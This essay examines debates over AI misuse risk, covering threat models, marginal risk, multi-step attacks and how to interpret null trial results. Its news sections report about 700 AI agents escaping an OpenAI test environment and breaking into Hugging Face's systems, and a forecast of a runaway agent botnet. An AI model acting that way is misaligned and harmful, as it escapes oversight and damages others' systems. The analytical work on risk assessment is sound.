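# Alarm and complacency about AI misuse: how to reason when the current evidence shows no effect

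## What the two sides accuse each other of

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Examples include a swindler having a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank, or a terrorist asking it for help with a pathogen. People have repeated the same argument about how serious this danger is ever since capable chatbots reached the public. Some warn that AI will let attackers do what they could not do before. Others reply that studies find little effect of that kind, or that the predicted attacks have not come. They call the warning alarmist, and the people who gave it call the reply complacent.

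### The dispute of September 2026

The quarrel reached a mass audience in September 2026, through a warning that was more about extinction than misuse. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They also made a claim directly relevant to misuse, that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills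 all humans within a decade.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named loss of control, "misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism" and economic disruption as serious risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He was responding partly to an incident that summer, when about 700 AI agents, models that take actions on a computer by themselves, got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also conceded AI could go "very badly", and that Elon Musk of xAI pointed to a 2014 post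 saying AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Many of the replies accused them of fear-mongering. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's chips, said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang called the warnings irresponsible but granted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes an interview a few days later in which Huang used the word "alarmist" and said of those who foresee doom that "their track record is horrible". According to a Chinese-language column, *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (商隐社, 2026), President Trump phoned in to a conference where Huang was on stage and dismissed the fears as a hoax. Other critics were less concerned with whether the warnings were sincere, and called them a distraction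 from harms already under way. The public seems to have sided with the alarm. *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026) cites polling by Politico in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

### Some basic terms

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To compare models, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions in virology. A high score is evidence that a model can do those tasks, but it doesn't measure what a person with bad intentions could achieve with the model's help. To study that, researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an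 AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task. Fifty have only a web search engine, and ten of them finish. The other fifty also have a chatbot, and fifteen finish. The measured uplift is ten percentage points. But if the chatbot made no difference, and the same 25 people would have finished anyway, dividing the beginners at random would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant. The trial has a null result, the term for a study or record that finds no statistically significant effect, or no events. One reader could report that the chatbot raised the number of successes by half, another that the study found no significant effect, and both would have the numbers right.

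### Alarmism and complacency

The two sides accuse each other of alarmism and complacency, words that are used as insults here but can also serve as descriptions. Alarmism is stating a risk with more confidence or urgency than the evidence available at the time supports. Complacency is stating that a risk is absent or small with more confidence than that evidence supports. Both are failures of calibration, which is the match between a speaker's confidence and the confidence the evidence justifies. One can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rains. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. For a single claim about a new technology, there is nothing to count, so one can only compare the claim with the evidence for it.

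Whether a prediction is alarmist depends on the evidence available at the time. Suppose an analyst at a cybersecurity agency learns that a new model can find a certain flaw in the software that runs water-treatment plants. Criminals exploited the last three flaws of that kind within months, and the agency has seen them sharing information about this one. The analyst says that an attack within the year is more likely than not, and urges the plants to install a fix. No attack comes, even at the plants that ignored the advice, and engineers later discover that a quirk of the equipment made the flaw useless to attackers. The prediction was false but not alarmist, because nobody knew about the quirk when the analyst made it, and the available evidence pointed towards an attack.

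Suppose a minister is asked whether a new chatbot could help someone make a poison, and answers that there is no danger at all. The minister has seen no test of this chatbot, only a newspaper story in which an older one gave muddled answers. Months later, a careful trial finds that the new chatbot is no help either. The minister's reassurance was true but complacent, because it relied on a story about a different chatbot and would have been just as firm if the new one were dangerous.

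Outcomes are some evidence of how well a person reasoned. Someone whose confident warnings fail repeatedly is probably reading the evidence badly, which is the serious point in Huang's remark about track records. A single outcome is much weaker evidence, and judging these two cases that way would encourage the analyst to keep quiet and the minister to carry on.

On these definitions, the size of a number does not settle whether a statement is alarmist or complacent. Huang's zero is fairly easy to classify as complacent, because it leaves no room for doubt and hardly any forecast about a fast-changing technology has grounds that strong. Hubinger's 10% is harder to classify. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that it "seems plucked out of thin air". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer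 of the field who puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, has called such estimates a "wild guess", as Scribner notes. Presenting such a figure as a guess does not overstate the evidence, but presenting it as a finding would overstate it badly. In a passage quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, Amodei asks that the search for danger be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger" as well. By the same standard, people who see no danger should be open to evidence of it, and the minister fails that test.

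### Three questions in one quarrel

Much of the hostility comes from people answering one question with evidence about another. Trials and incident records are evidence about whether AI gives attackers serious help today. Whether it will do so later is a forecast. What companies and governments should do meanwhile depends on both answers, and on what burdens the precautions impose and on whom. Someone can consistently hold that today's models add little, that models two years from now may add a lot, and that the time to prepare is now. Another person can accept the same facts and forecast and still think every proposed law is worse than the danger.

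Amodei's position shows that judgements about present facts and forecasts can change separately. Amodei argues that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Three years later Amodei wants a slowdown, which is consistent with the earlier view because the facts had changed. The worry about a botnet is a forecast for March to September 2027, so a quiet autumn in 2026 does not refute it. Nor is it established by the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

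Both sides make mistakes here. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that leads to extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" The complaint is fair, since a present incident doesn't support a claim about the end of humanity without further argument. The incident's significance for the present is also open to dispute. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, attributes it to poor security at OpenAI, whose engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Huang's demand that everyone be "evidence based" has the opposite fault. It is a reasonable rule for describing today's models, but if it were applied strictly to forecasts, with only observed harm counting as evidence, it would forbid any warning about a system that nobody has built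 yet.

Huang and Amodei disagree less about what to do than their language suggests. Huang wants companies to put engineering effort into safety and verification, and Hong reports that he told CBS, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. They disagree about regulation, because Huang thinks existing rules should hold companies to account before legislators write new ones, while Amodei wants governments to require every leading developer to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Others reach a policy without any long-range forecast. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports the view among security experts that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

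### Four positions

Dividing the debate into two sides is a simplification. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and at least four positions are worth distinguishing.

Some people expect catastrophe, or think it likely enough to outweigh everything else. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano wrote that if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently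 lose control of it". Some in this group put the risk only somewhat above 10%, so they think survival is much more likely than catastrophe. The group mainly fears the AI systems themselves. Axios lists attackers armed with AI as a separate path to disaster, and a study of whether chatbots help amateurs in a laboratory would barely affect the argument about loss of control.

Others, including Amodei, fear severe misuse soon. Amodei also fears loss of control (the botnet in his September essay is the work of runaway agents, with no criminal directing them). According to the news site Semafor, his January 2026 essay listed individuals creating bioweapons among the plausible disasters. In June he asked for mandatory testing of models for cyber and biological risks, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) immediately predicted that critics would call the frightening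 scenarios a marketing ploy. His most recent statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. It argues that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". Such a warning rests on assumptions about safeguards, so a fair critic has to ask what they are before calling it exaggerated.

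A third group sees AI as an ordinary technology, if a very important one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so the name does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject the habit, common to utopian and dystopian forecasts, of treating AI as "akin to a separate species". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They also doubt that today's progress leads quickly to superintelligence. But comparing AI to the internet does not imply that it is safe, since criminals use the internet too, and does not support putting the probability of harm from misuse at zero.

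Other critics say that talk of future risk hides present harm. Ball calls the dangers of AI "real and present" and names fraud, sexual images of children, breach of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar whom Ball cites, thinks that claims about existential threats may create a convenient smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that the priority should be to work out "which harms are most likely", because pure speculation is limited only by the imagination. Neither Ball nor Salvaggio relies on a charge of bad faith. Salvaggio says the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds", and Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote. Whether alarm about the future draws attention or laws away from the present is an empirical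 question, and Stilgoe says only that it may. Much of Ball's list is itself misuse of AI, so the disagreement with Amodei is over which misuse should be treated as urgent.

Whether someone is an alarmist or a sceptic about AI therefore depends on the risk in question. Amodei, who is often accused of doom-mongering, makes the same accusation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He complains about people who in 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", which is nearly the definition of alarmism given above. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, thinks Senator Bernie Sanders was talking nonsense when he ranked AI as probably a greater danger than nuclear war, and calls the case for it "mere speculation". Yet Marcus is "sure" that bad actors will use AI to attack poorly protected infrastructure and cheat people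 of their money, and he accepts that fear of misuse causing a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is "perhaps a legitimate worry".

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, draws much the same line between the risks. Das told ABC News that shortages of computing power and good data limit how far the models can improve, and that nobody has yet offered "a compelling argument" of how extinction could materially happen. But Das also sees "a real risk that these technologies drastically lower the barrier for bad actors". That harm has a path that can be described. A malevolent person asks a model for instructions for a biological agent or some other weapon, makes it, and releases it. This short account skips over how instructions become a weapon, but it includes an attacker and the point at which the model would help.

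## What makes a misuse claim plausible

Almost any misuse of AI is conceivable, meaning that someone can describe it without contradiction. A misuse claim is plausible if someone can also explain how the harm would happen, in a way that fits what people know about attackers, their tools and the defences they face. It is demonstrated once investigators have traced real harm to the use of a model. Das's account of a chatbot-assisted attack is conceivable as it stands, and would become plausible if someone explained how the attacker would turn the instructions into a weapon.

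OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangers the company tests its models for, counts a risk as plausible only if one can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that advanced AI opens up. Some sceptics have no category for risks that are plausible but not yet observed. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts the dangers of AI into the "observable", such as lost jobs, and the "speculative", such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. El Louadi is writing about extinction, but if the scheme were applied to misuse, it would put a film plot in the same class as a bank fraud that nobody has tried but whose steps have each worked in other crimes.

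### Threat models

A misuse claim needs a threat model to be plausible rather than just conceivable. A threat model states who would attack, what steps they would take, and where AI would help. The practice comes from computer security, and AI companies have adopted it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, uses threat models to decide which of a model's abilities to test.

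A good threat model also includes a reason to think that the step where AI helps was holding attackers back. For example, a gang that speaks only English might defraud lonely people by text message. It buys phone numbers, befriends its targets, asks them for money and moves it abroad. A chatbot now lets the gang do the same in Portuguese. The claim that Portuguese speakers will lose money to this gang has an actor, a chain of steps and a step where AI helps. It also has a bottleneck, because the gang already had the phone numbers and bank accounts and lacked only the language. If the gang had no way to move money out of Portugal, the chatbot would not increase its income there.

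*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection of this kind to a 2023 study showing that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues think that running the fake accounts and hiding them from a platform's moderators probably costs more than the writing. If so, cheaper text may not lead to much more propaganda.

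Plausibility also depends on the attacker, since a state with its own laboratories already has the expertise a chatbot would offer. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. They are among the least able attackers today, so AI could add more to what they can do.

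### Marginal risk

An attacker who gets help from a chatbot might have found the same help in a library. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools, such as the internet, already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-element framework for assessing it. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) anyone can download. The developer of an open model cannot take it back or watch what people do with it. The framework also suits other models.

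In spear phishing, a fraudster sends an email tailored to one victim. An analyst assessing whether a model would make this worse first identifies the threat: who the fraudsters are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The analyst then estimates the existing risk, which is the harm such emails do without the model, and describes existing defences, such as spam filters and operating system warnings. It makes sense to look for evidence of marginal risk only after these steps. A model that writes better emails adds little risk if filters still block them, as they may if they check the sender and links but not the prose. Defences can also improve in response, sometimes with the help of AI, so the analyst estimates how easy the new risk will be to defend against. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve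 or criminals will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Nearly all identified the threat clearly, and the gaps were mostly in the comparison. The study of spear phishing did not examine whether AI-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. The malware study named no particular attacker and did not discuss how common such attacks already were. The study of pandemic pathogens did not compare a model's answers with what anyone could find on the internet, and left out existing controls on buying materials. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in four of the seven studies. The one complete study, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, measured how common such images already were on the relevant forums and explained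 how a surge of them would burden moderators and the police.

This scorecard is easy to overinterpret because it covers one study per misuse, and studies did not have to compare AI with older tools to be included. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Such a study leaves open whether the risk has gone up.

They also assessed two cases themselves and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding security flaws in software. Hackers had used tools for this for years, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open model adapted to a particular person lets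 people without any skill produce them. Several incidents had already caused clear harm, and nobody can withdraw the models because they run on an ordinary laptop.

The conclusion about security flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking into a company's systems by themselves, so anyone who cites the conclusion today needs to recheck those assumptions.

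The size of a marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten models raises the share of beginners who can complete some dangerous task by two percentage points over the model before. Together they add twenty points, although no single release adds much. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But it also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stricter than the competitor's. Without the last condition, each company could cite the others to justify loosening its safeguards a little further.

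### A chain of steps

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so help with one step can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose a gang wants to counterfeit banknotes. It has to learn how the mint makes the genuine ones, obtain the special paper, print convincing copies, and spend them without arrest. Its chances of managing these steps are 20%, 0.1%, 50% and 40%. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chances at the others, the chance of managing all four is the product:

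0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

Now a chatbot explains the mint's methods so well that the chance of success at the first step triples, to 60%. The overall chance triples too, to 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300. The gang will still almost certainly fail, because it can't get the paper, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that AI has tripled its chances.

If AI also helped the gang set up a convincing front company, and that raised the gang's chance of getting the paper to 10%, the overall chance would rise to 1.2%. The chatbot's lessons would then add 800 chances in 100,000, compared with 8 in 100,000 when the paper was nearly unobtainable. So a finding that AI help with one step is harmless can stop being true when another step becomes easier.

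*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) sets out this reasoning for biological attacks. In its model, an attacker's chance of completing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power (roughly, skill and resources), and powerful attackers are rare. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most, as the need for the right paper does for the counterfeiters. The model also implies that if an attack with many steps did occur, the attacker would probably be one of the rare powerful ones, because weak attackers seldom complete every step. As the number of steps falls, an attack can quickly become more likely to come from a weak attacker. AI that removed steps could therefore change who is likely to carry out an attack as well as how often attacks happen.

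The steps in a real attack are seldom independent. If one gang in ten can do both of two steps and the rest can do neither, each step has a success rate of 10%. Multiplying the rates gives 1% for the pair, but the correct figure is 10%. Attackers can also try again after a failure or find a way around the hard step, and multiplying the rates for one attempt at one sequence of steps accounts for neither.

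Righetti models the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf. The model combines estimates of how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. If AI could coach beginners through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added new safeguards, the central estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The estimate with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15%, the same as the central estimate without AI, to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. They gave these figures while reviewing Righetti's, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

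A 1% yearly chance matters when the central estimate of the death toll is 2.5 million. Taken to the extreme, though, multiplying probability by harm lets a tiny chance of a vast enough harm justify almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed also doubted that any single technical step blocks every attempt. If they are right, there is no equivalent of the banknote paper, and AI that lowered several moderate barriers at once would do more harm than we would expect from its effect on any one of them.

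### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail against the alarm. It reviews the public evidence for two threat models. In the first, a chatbot gives a would-be attacker information and helps with planning. In the second, specialised AI tools trained on biological data help someone design a more dangerous biological agent.

They observe that an early and alarming study of chatbots had no comparison with people using only the internet, and that no later study with such a comparison had established a statistically significant uplift. But their main argument is that information is an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that biologists acquire by working in a laboratory. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access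 to materials. They knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later steps.

Peppin and colleagues argue that the specialised tools were unreliable even for their intended scientific work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gave drug designers a poorer starting point than laboratory measurements did. The data for training such tools are expensive and often proprietary, so they expect progress to be slow and uneven. Using the tools also takes expertise, which largely confines the danger to states and other sophisticated users. They conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but add that dismissing it "would be irresponsible". They call for whole-chain analysis, which studies how AI affects every stage of an attack, from idea to release. Most current tests measure only what a model knows about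 biology.

This is the argument about the counterfeiters and their paper, and it was a strong one for the chatbots of 2024. Its weakest point is tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues quote OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models could not replace "hands-on laboratory skills". Righetti treats that as the barrier to watch, since a later model might teach those skills and troubleshoot failed experiments. Righetti also notes that in 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Whole-chain analysis is also limited because nobody can ethically run the whole chain as an experiment, so it has to combine tests of some steps with estimates of the others.

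A broader complaint is that warnings about AI rest on stories. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that stories persuade by being coherent, and that someone can always write another with a different ending. It adds that putting invented numbers into a model doesn't turn them into evidence. The post is about predictions of human-level AI, but stories about misuse also have a long history. A 2003 article on synthetic biology opened by claiming that "the advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off", and a 2008 article asked readers to imagine almost anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) lists the belief that amateur biology could equip bioterrorists among the field's "myths".

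Adding steps to a misuse story often makes it more convincing, but each added step that has to succeed lowers the story's probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

### Arguing from mechanism

The reply to the sceptics is that an unprecedented harm has no victims to count, so people who want to prevent it have to argue from how it would happen. An engineer can show in this way that a bridge will collapse under a train heavier than any that has crossed it. Shah and colleagues write of severe harms that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding how to prevent them. OpenAI likewise accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

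The engineer's argument is more than a story because others can check the weight of the train and the strength of the steel. They can check a threat model in the same way, because even an unprecedented attack may consist mostly of steps that have precedents. Historians can study how often people with the right training have attempted something similar, and researchers can test how many beginners learn a comparable but harmless technique. In the comments under the forum post, one reader objects that weak evidence is still evidence, and that doing nothing is also a decision to be made on the available evidence. The critic answers that money spent on a speculative danger could go to a cause with proven benefits. They disagree about how much evidence a decision requires, but both can accept that a checked mechanism is some evidence.

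Knowing how a misuse could happen doesn't establish how likely it is, however. Engineers know the strength of steel far better than anyone knows how many people want to start an epidemic. Several of Righetti's numbers are personal judgements, as Righetti acknowledges, so the complaint about invented numbers has some force. But the estimates are public, so a critic can replace the ones that look wrong and see how much the answer changes. Even Shah and colleagues, who are cautious, concentrate on dangers for which they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and leave the more speculative ones to later research.

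### "We cannot rule it out"

People often warn about AI misuse by saying that nobody can rule the danger out. Sometimes they are reporting the result of a test. Developers can give a model tasks that any system capable of seriously helping an attacker should be able to do. If the model fails, the developers have grounds for saying that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, they lose that reassurance, but the model may still lack something else an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

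Suppose 10 out of every 100 models are dangerous, and all the dangerous ones would pass the test, as would 30% of the harmless ones. Then 37 models pass, of which 10 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 27%. In that case, "We cannot rule it out" is informative and may justify precautions like those OpenAI has taken on such grounds, although the model is still probably harmless.

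Without a test, saying that misuse hasn't been ruled out is an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of disproof as support. Nobody has ruled out that a chatbot will help someone invent a new poison, but the same is true of a chemistry textbook. The statement therefore gives no reason to change an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

One can tell the two apart by asking what result would have led the speaker to rule the danger out. OpenAI makes this harder to answer by treating any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may achieve. The caution is reasonable, because users do find ways to get more out of a model after its release. But if no score is ever low enough to clear a model, failing to clear it isn't evidence of danger. The developer therefore has to say in advance how far beyond the test result it expects users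 to get.

Anyone who issues a warning should likewise be able to name an observation that would count against it. The claim about the text-message gang would look weak if the gang's Portuguese messages fooled nobody. By Righetti's threshold, a model counts as an AI laboratory coach if, in a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who complete the work is ten percentage points higher with the model than without it. If a large, well-run trial found a much smaller difference, that would count against the claim that the model tested had crossed the threshold. Amodei's botnet forecast has a date, but it is about what a swarm of agents could do, so the absence of such a botnet in 2027 would count against it only weakly. A warning that AI will eventually help terrorists is even harder to test, because a year without an attack is consistent with one coming later.

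Sceptics should also be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Someone who thinks the need for tacit knowledge will stop amateurs, for example, should be able to say how many amateurs would have to succeed in a trial to prove them wrong.

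## What a null result can and cannot show

Suppose researchers run a trial of that kind, and the amateurs with a chatbot do about as well as those without one. A sceptic will probably take this as evidence that the chatbot adds little, and the usual reply is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Whether that reply is right depends on how likely the study was to find an effect if there was one.

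### The slogan and the fishing net

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" dates back at least to the 1890s, when British geologists were arguing over what had carried stray boulders across the country. One of them attributed it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. But in 1897 Bell argued that the sea had not covered the land in the period in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found hardly any. He was treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and his reasoning was sound because the traces of so large a sea would be hard to miss.

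The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a case in which the slogan holds. A scientist trawls the ocean with a net with two-inch holes. Everything in the catch is at least two inches long, so the scientist announces that all sea creatures are. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller creatures, which this net cannot catch. The objection is good because the net would come up without small creatures whether the sea held none or billions.

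The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in a 2009 paper on absence of evidence that failing to find something is strong evidence against its existence if a search would very probably have found it had it existed, and weak evidence otherwise. Few animals leave fossils, so the lack of a fossil linking two species counts only slightly against their common ancestry. Sober regards the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as strictly false but often harmless, because people lose little by treating very weak evidence as none.

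*The Bayes Who Wasn't There* quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that failing to find something is evidence against its existence. Before a search, a person's confidence that the thing exists must equal the average of what it would be after finding it and after failing to, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If finding it would raise their confidence, failing to find it must lower their confidence at least a little. Eddington's net is an exception only because it could never have caught a small fish.

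### Significance, intervals and power

In the earlier hypothetical trial of 100 beginners, 20% succeeded without a chatbot and 30% with one. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the chatbot has no effect, was about one in three. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 5%, so they accept a false positive in 5% of the studies where there is no effect. A p-value of one in three doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot has no effect, because the calculation assumes it has none and so can't measure how likely that assumption is to be true.

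A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of studies. For the beginners, the interval runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so the chatbot may have slightly lowered their success rate or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the chatbot truly raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with fifty people in each group would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. The trial would need nearly 300 people in each group to have 80% power.

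Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the habit of calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. They cite a review of 71 such trials in which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

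### How far a null should lower belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a new chatbot gives beginners an uplift of some particular size. If that judgement is well calibrated, 400 of 1,000 such chatbots give the uplift, and we can assume for simplicity that the other 600 give none. Researchers test them all with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. They miss the uplift in 80 of the 400 chatbots that give it, and correctly find nothing in 570 of the other 600. That makes 650 null results, and in 80 of them, or 12%, the uplift is real.

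If the power is only 20%, the researchers miss the uplift in 320 of the 400 cases where it is real. There are then 890 null results, and the uplift is real in 36% of them, barely below the original 40%.

The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If the effect is real, the probability of a null result is 1 minus the power. If there is no effect, it is 1 minus the false positive rate. So:

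odds after a null = odds before × (1 − power) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

A probability of 40% equals odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. With 80% power, the likelihood ratio for a null result is 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers the odds to 0.14. That is a probability of 12%, the same as the figure found by counting. With 20% power, the ratio is 0.84, and the odds fall only to 0.56, a probability of 36%.

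The null therefore cuts the odds by 79% in the stronger study and by 16% in the weaker one. The cut is proportional to the power minus the false positive rate, so it is zero when the two are equal. They were equal in the bleeding trial, which, according to Altman and Bland, had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that doctors would have cared about. The trial was as likely to come out null with that difference as without it.

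*A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* classifies results by a closely related number, the Bayes factor. A value below one third counts as evidence of absence, and a value near 1 counts as absence of evidence. On that scale, a null result from the study with 80% power is evidence of absence, while a null result from the study with 20% power is much closer to absence of evidence.

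Real null results vary just as widely. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 of them from a leading journal and found strong evidence for no effect on average, so it would be a mistake to apply the slogan to every null result. But the strength of the evidence varied greatly, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* examined 113 non-significant outcomes from trials that had counted as negative. For 23 of them, the probability that the treatment worked better than the alternative was above 90%.

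Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same null result without either making a mistake, as long as both update on it. If a study with 80% power finds no effect, someone who began 90% sure of an uplift should still be 65% sure, while someone who began 5% sure should drop to about 1%.

Several weak nulls can add up to strong evidence against an effect, but slowly. About nine independent nulls from studies with 20% power lower the odds of an effect as much as one null from a study with 80% power. Counting nulls can also mislead, because small studies may each miss an effect that is clear in their combined results. Altman and Bland give the example of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, for heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value because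 most of the trials had not reached significance.

### Two reassuring studies from 2024

In early 2024, two studies examined whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack. Neither found a significant effect, which reassured many readers. But the studies tested models from 2023, so their results don't show what current models can do.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), researchers at the think tank RAND and a consultancy played the attackers. Twelve teams of three each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios, working up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference with a p-value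 of 0.64.

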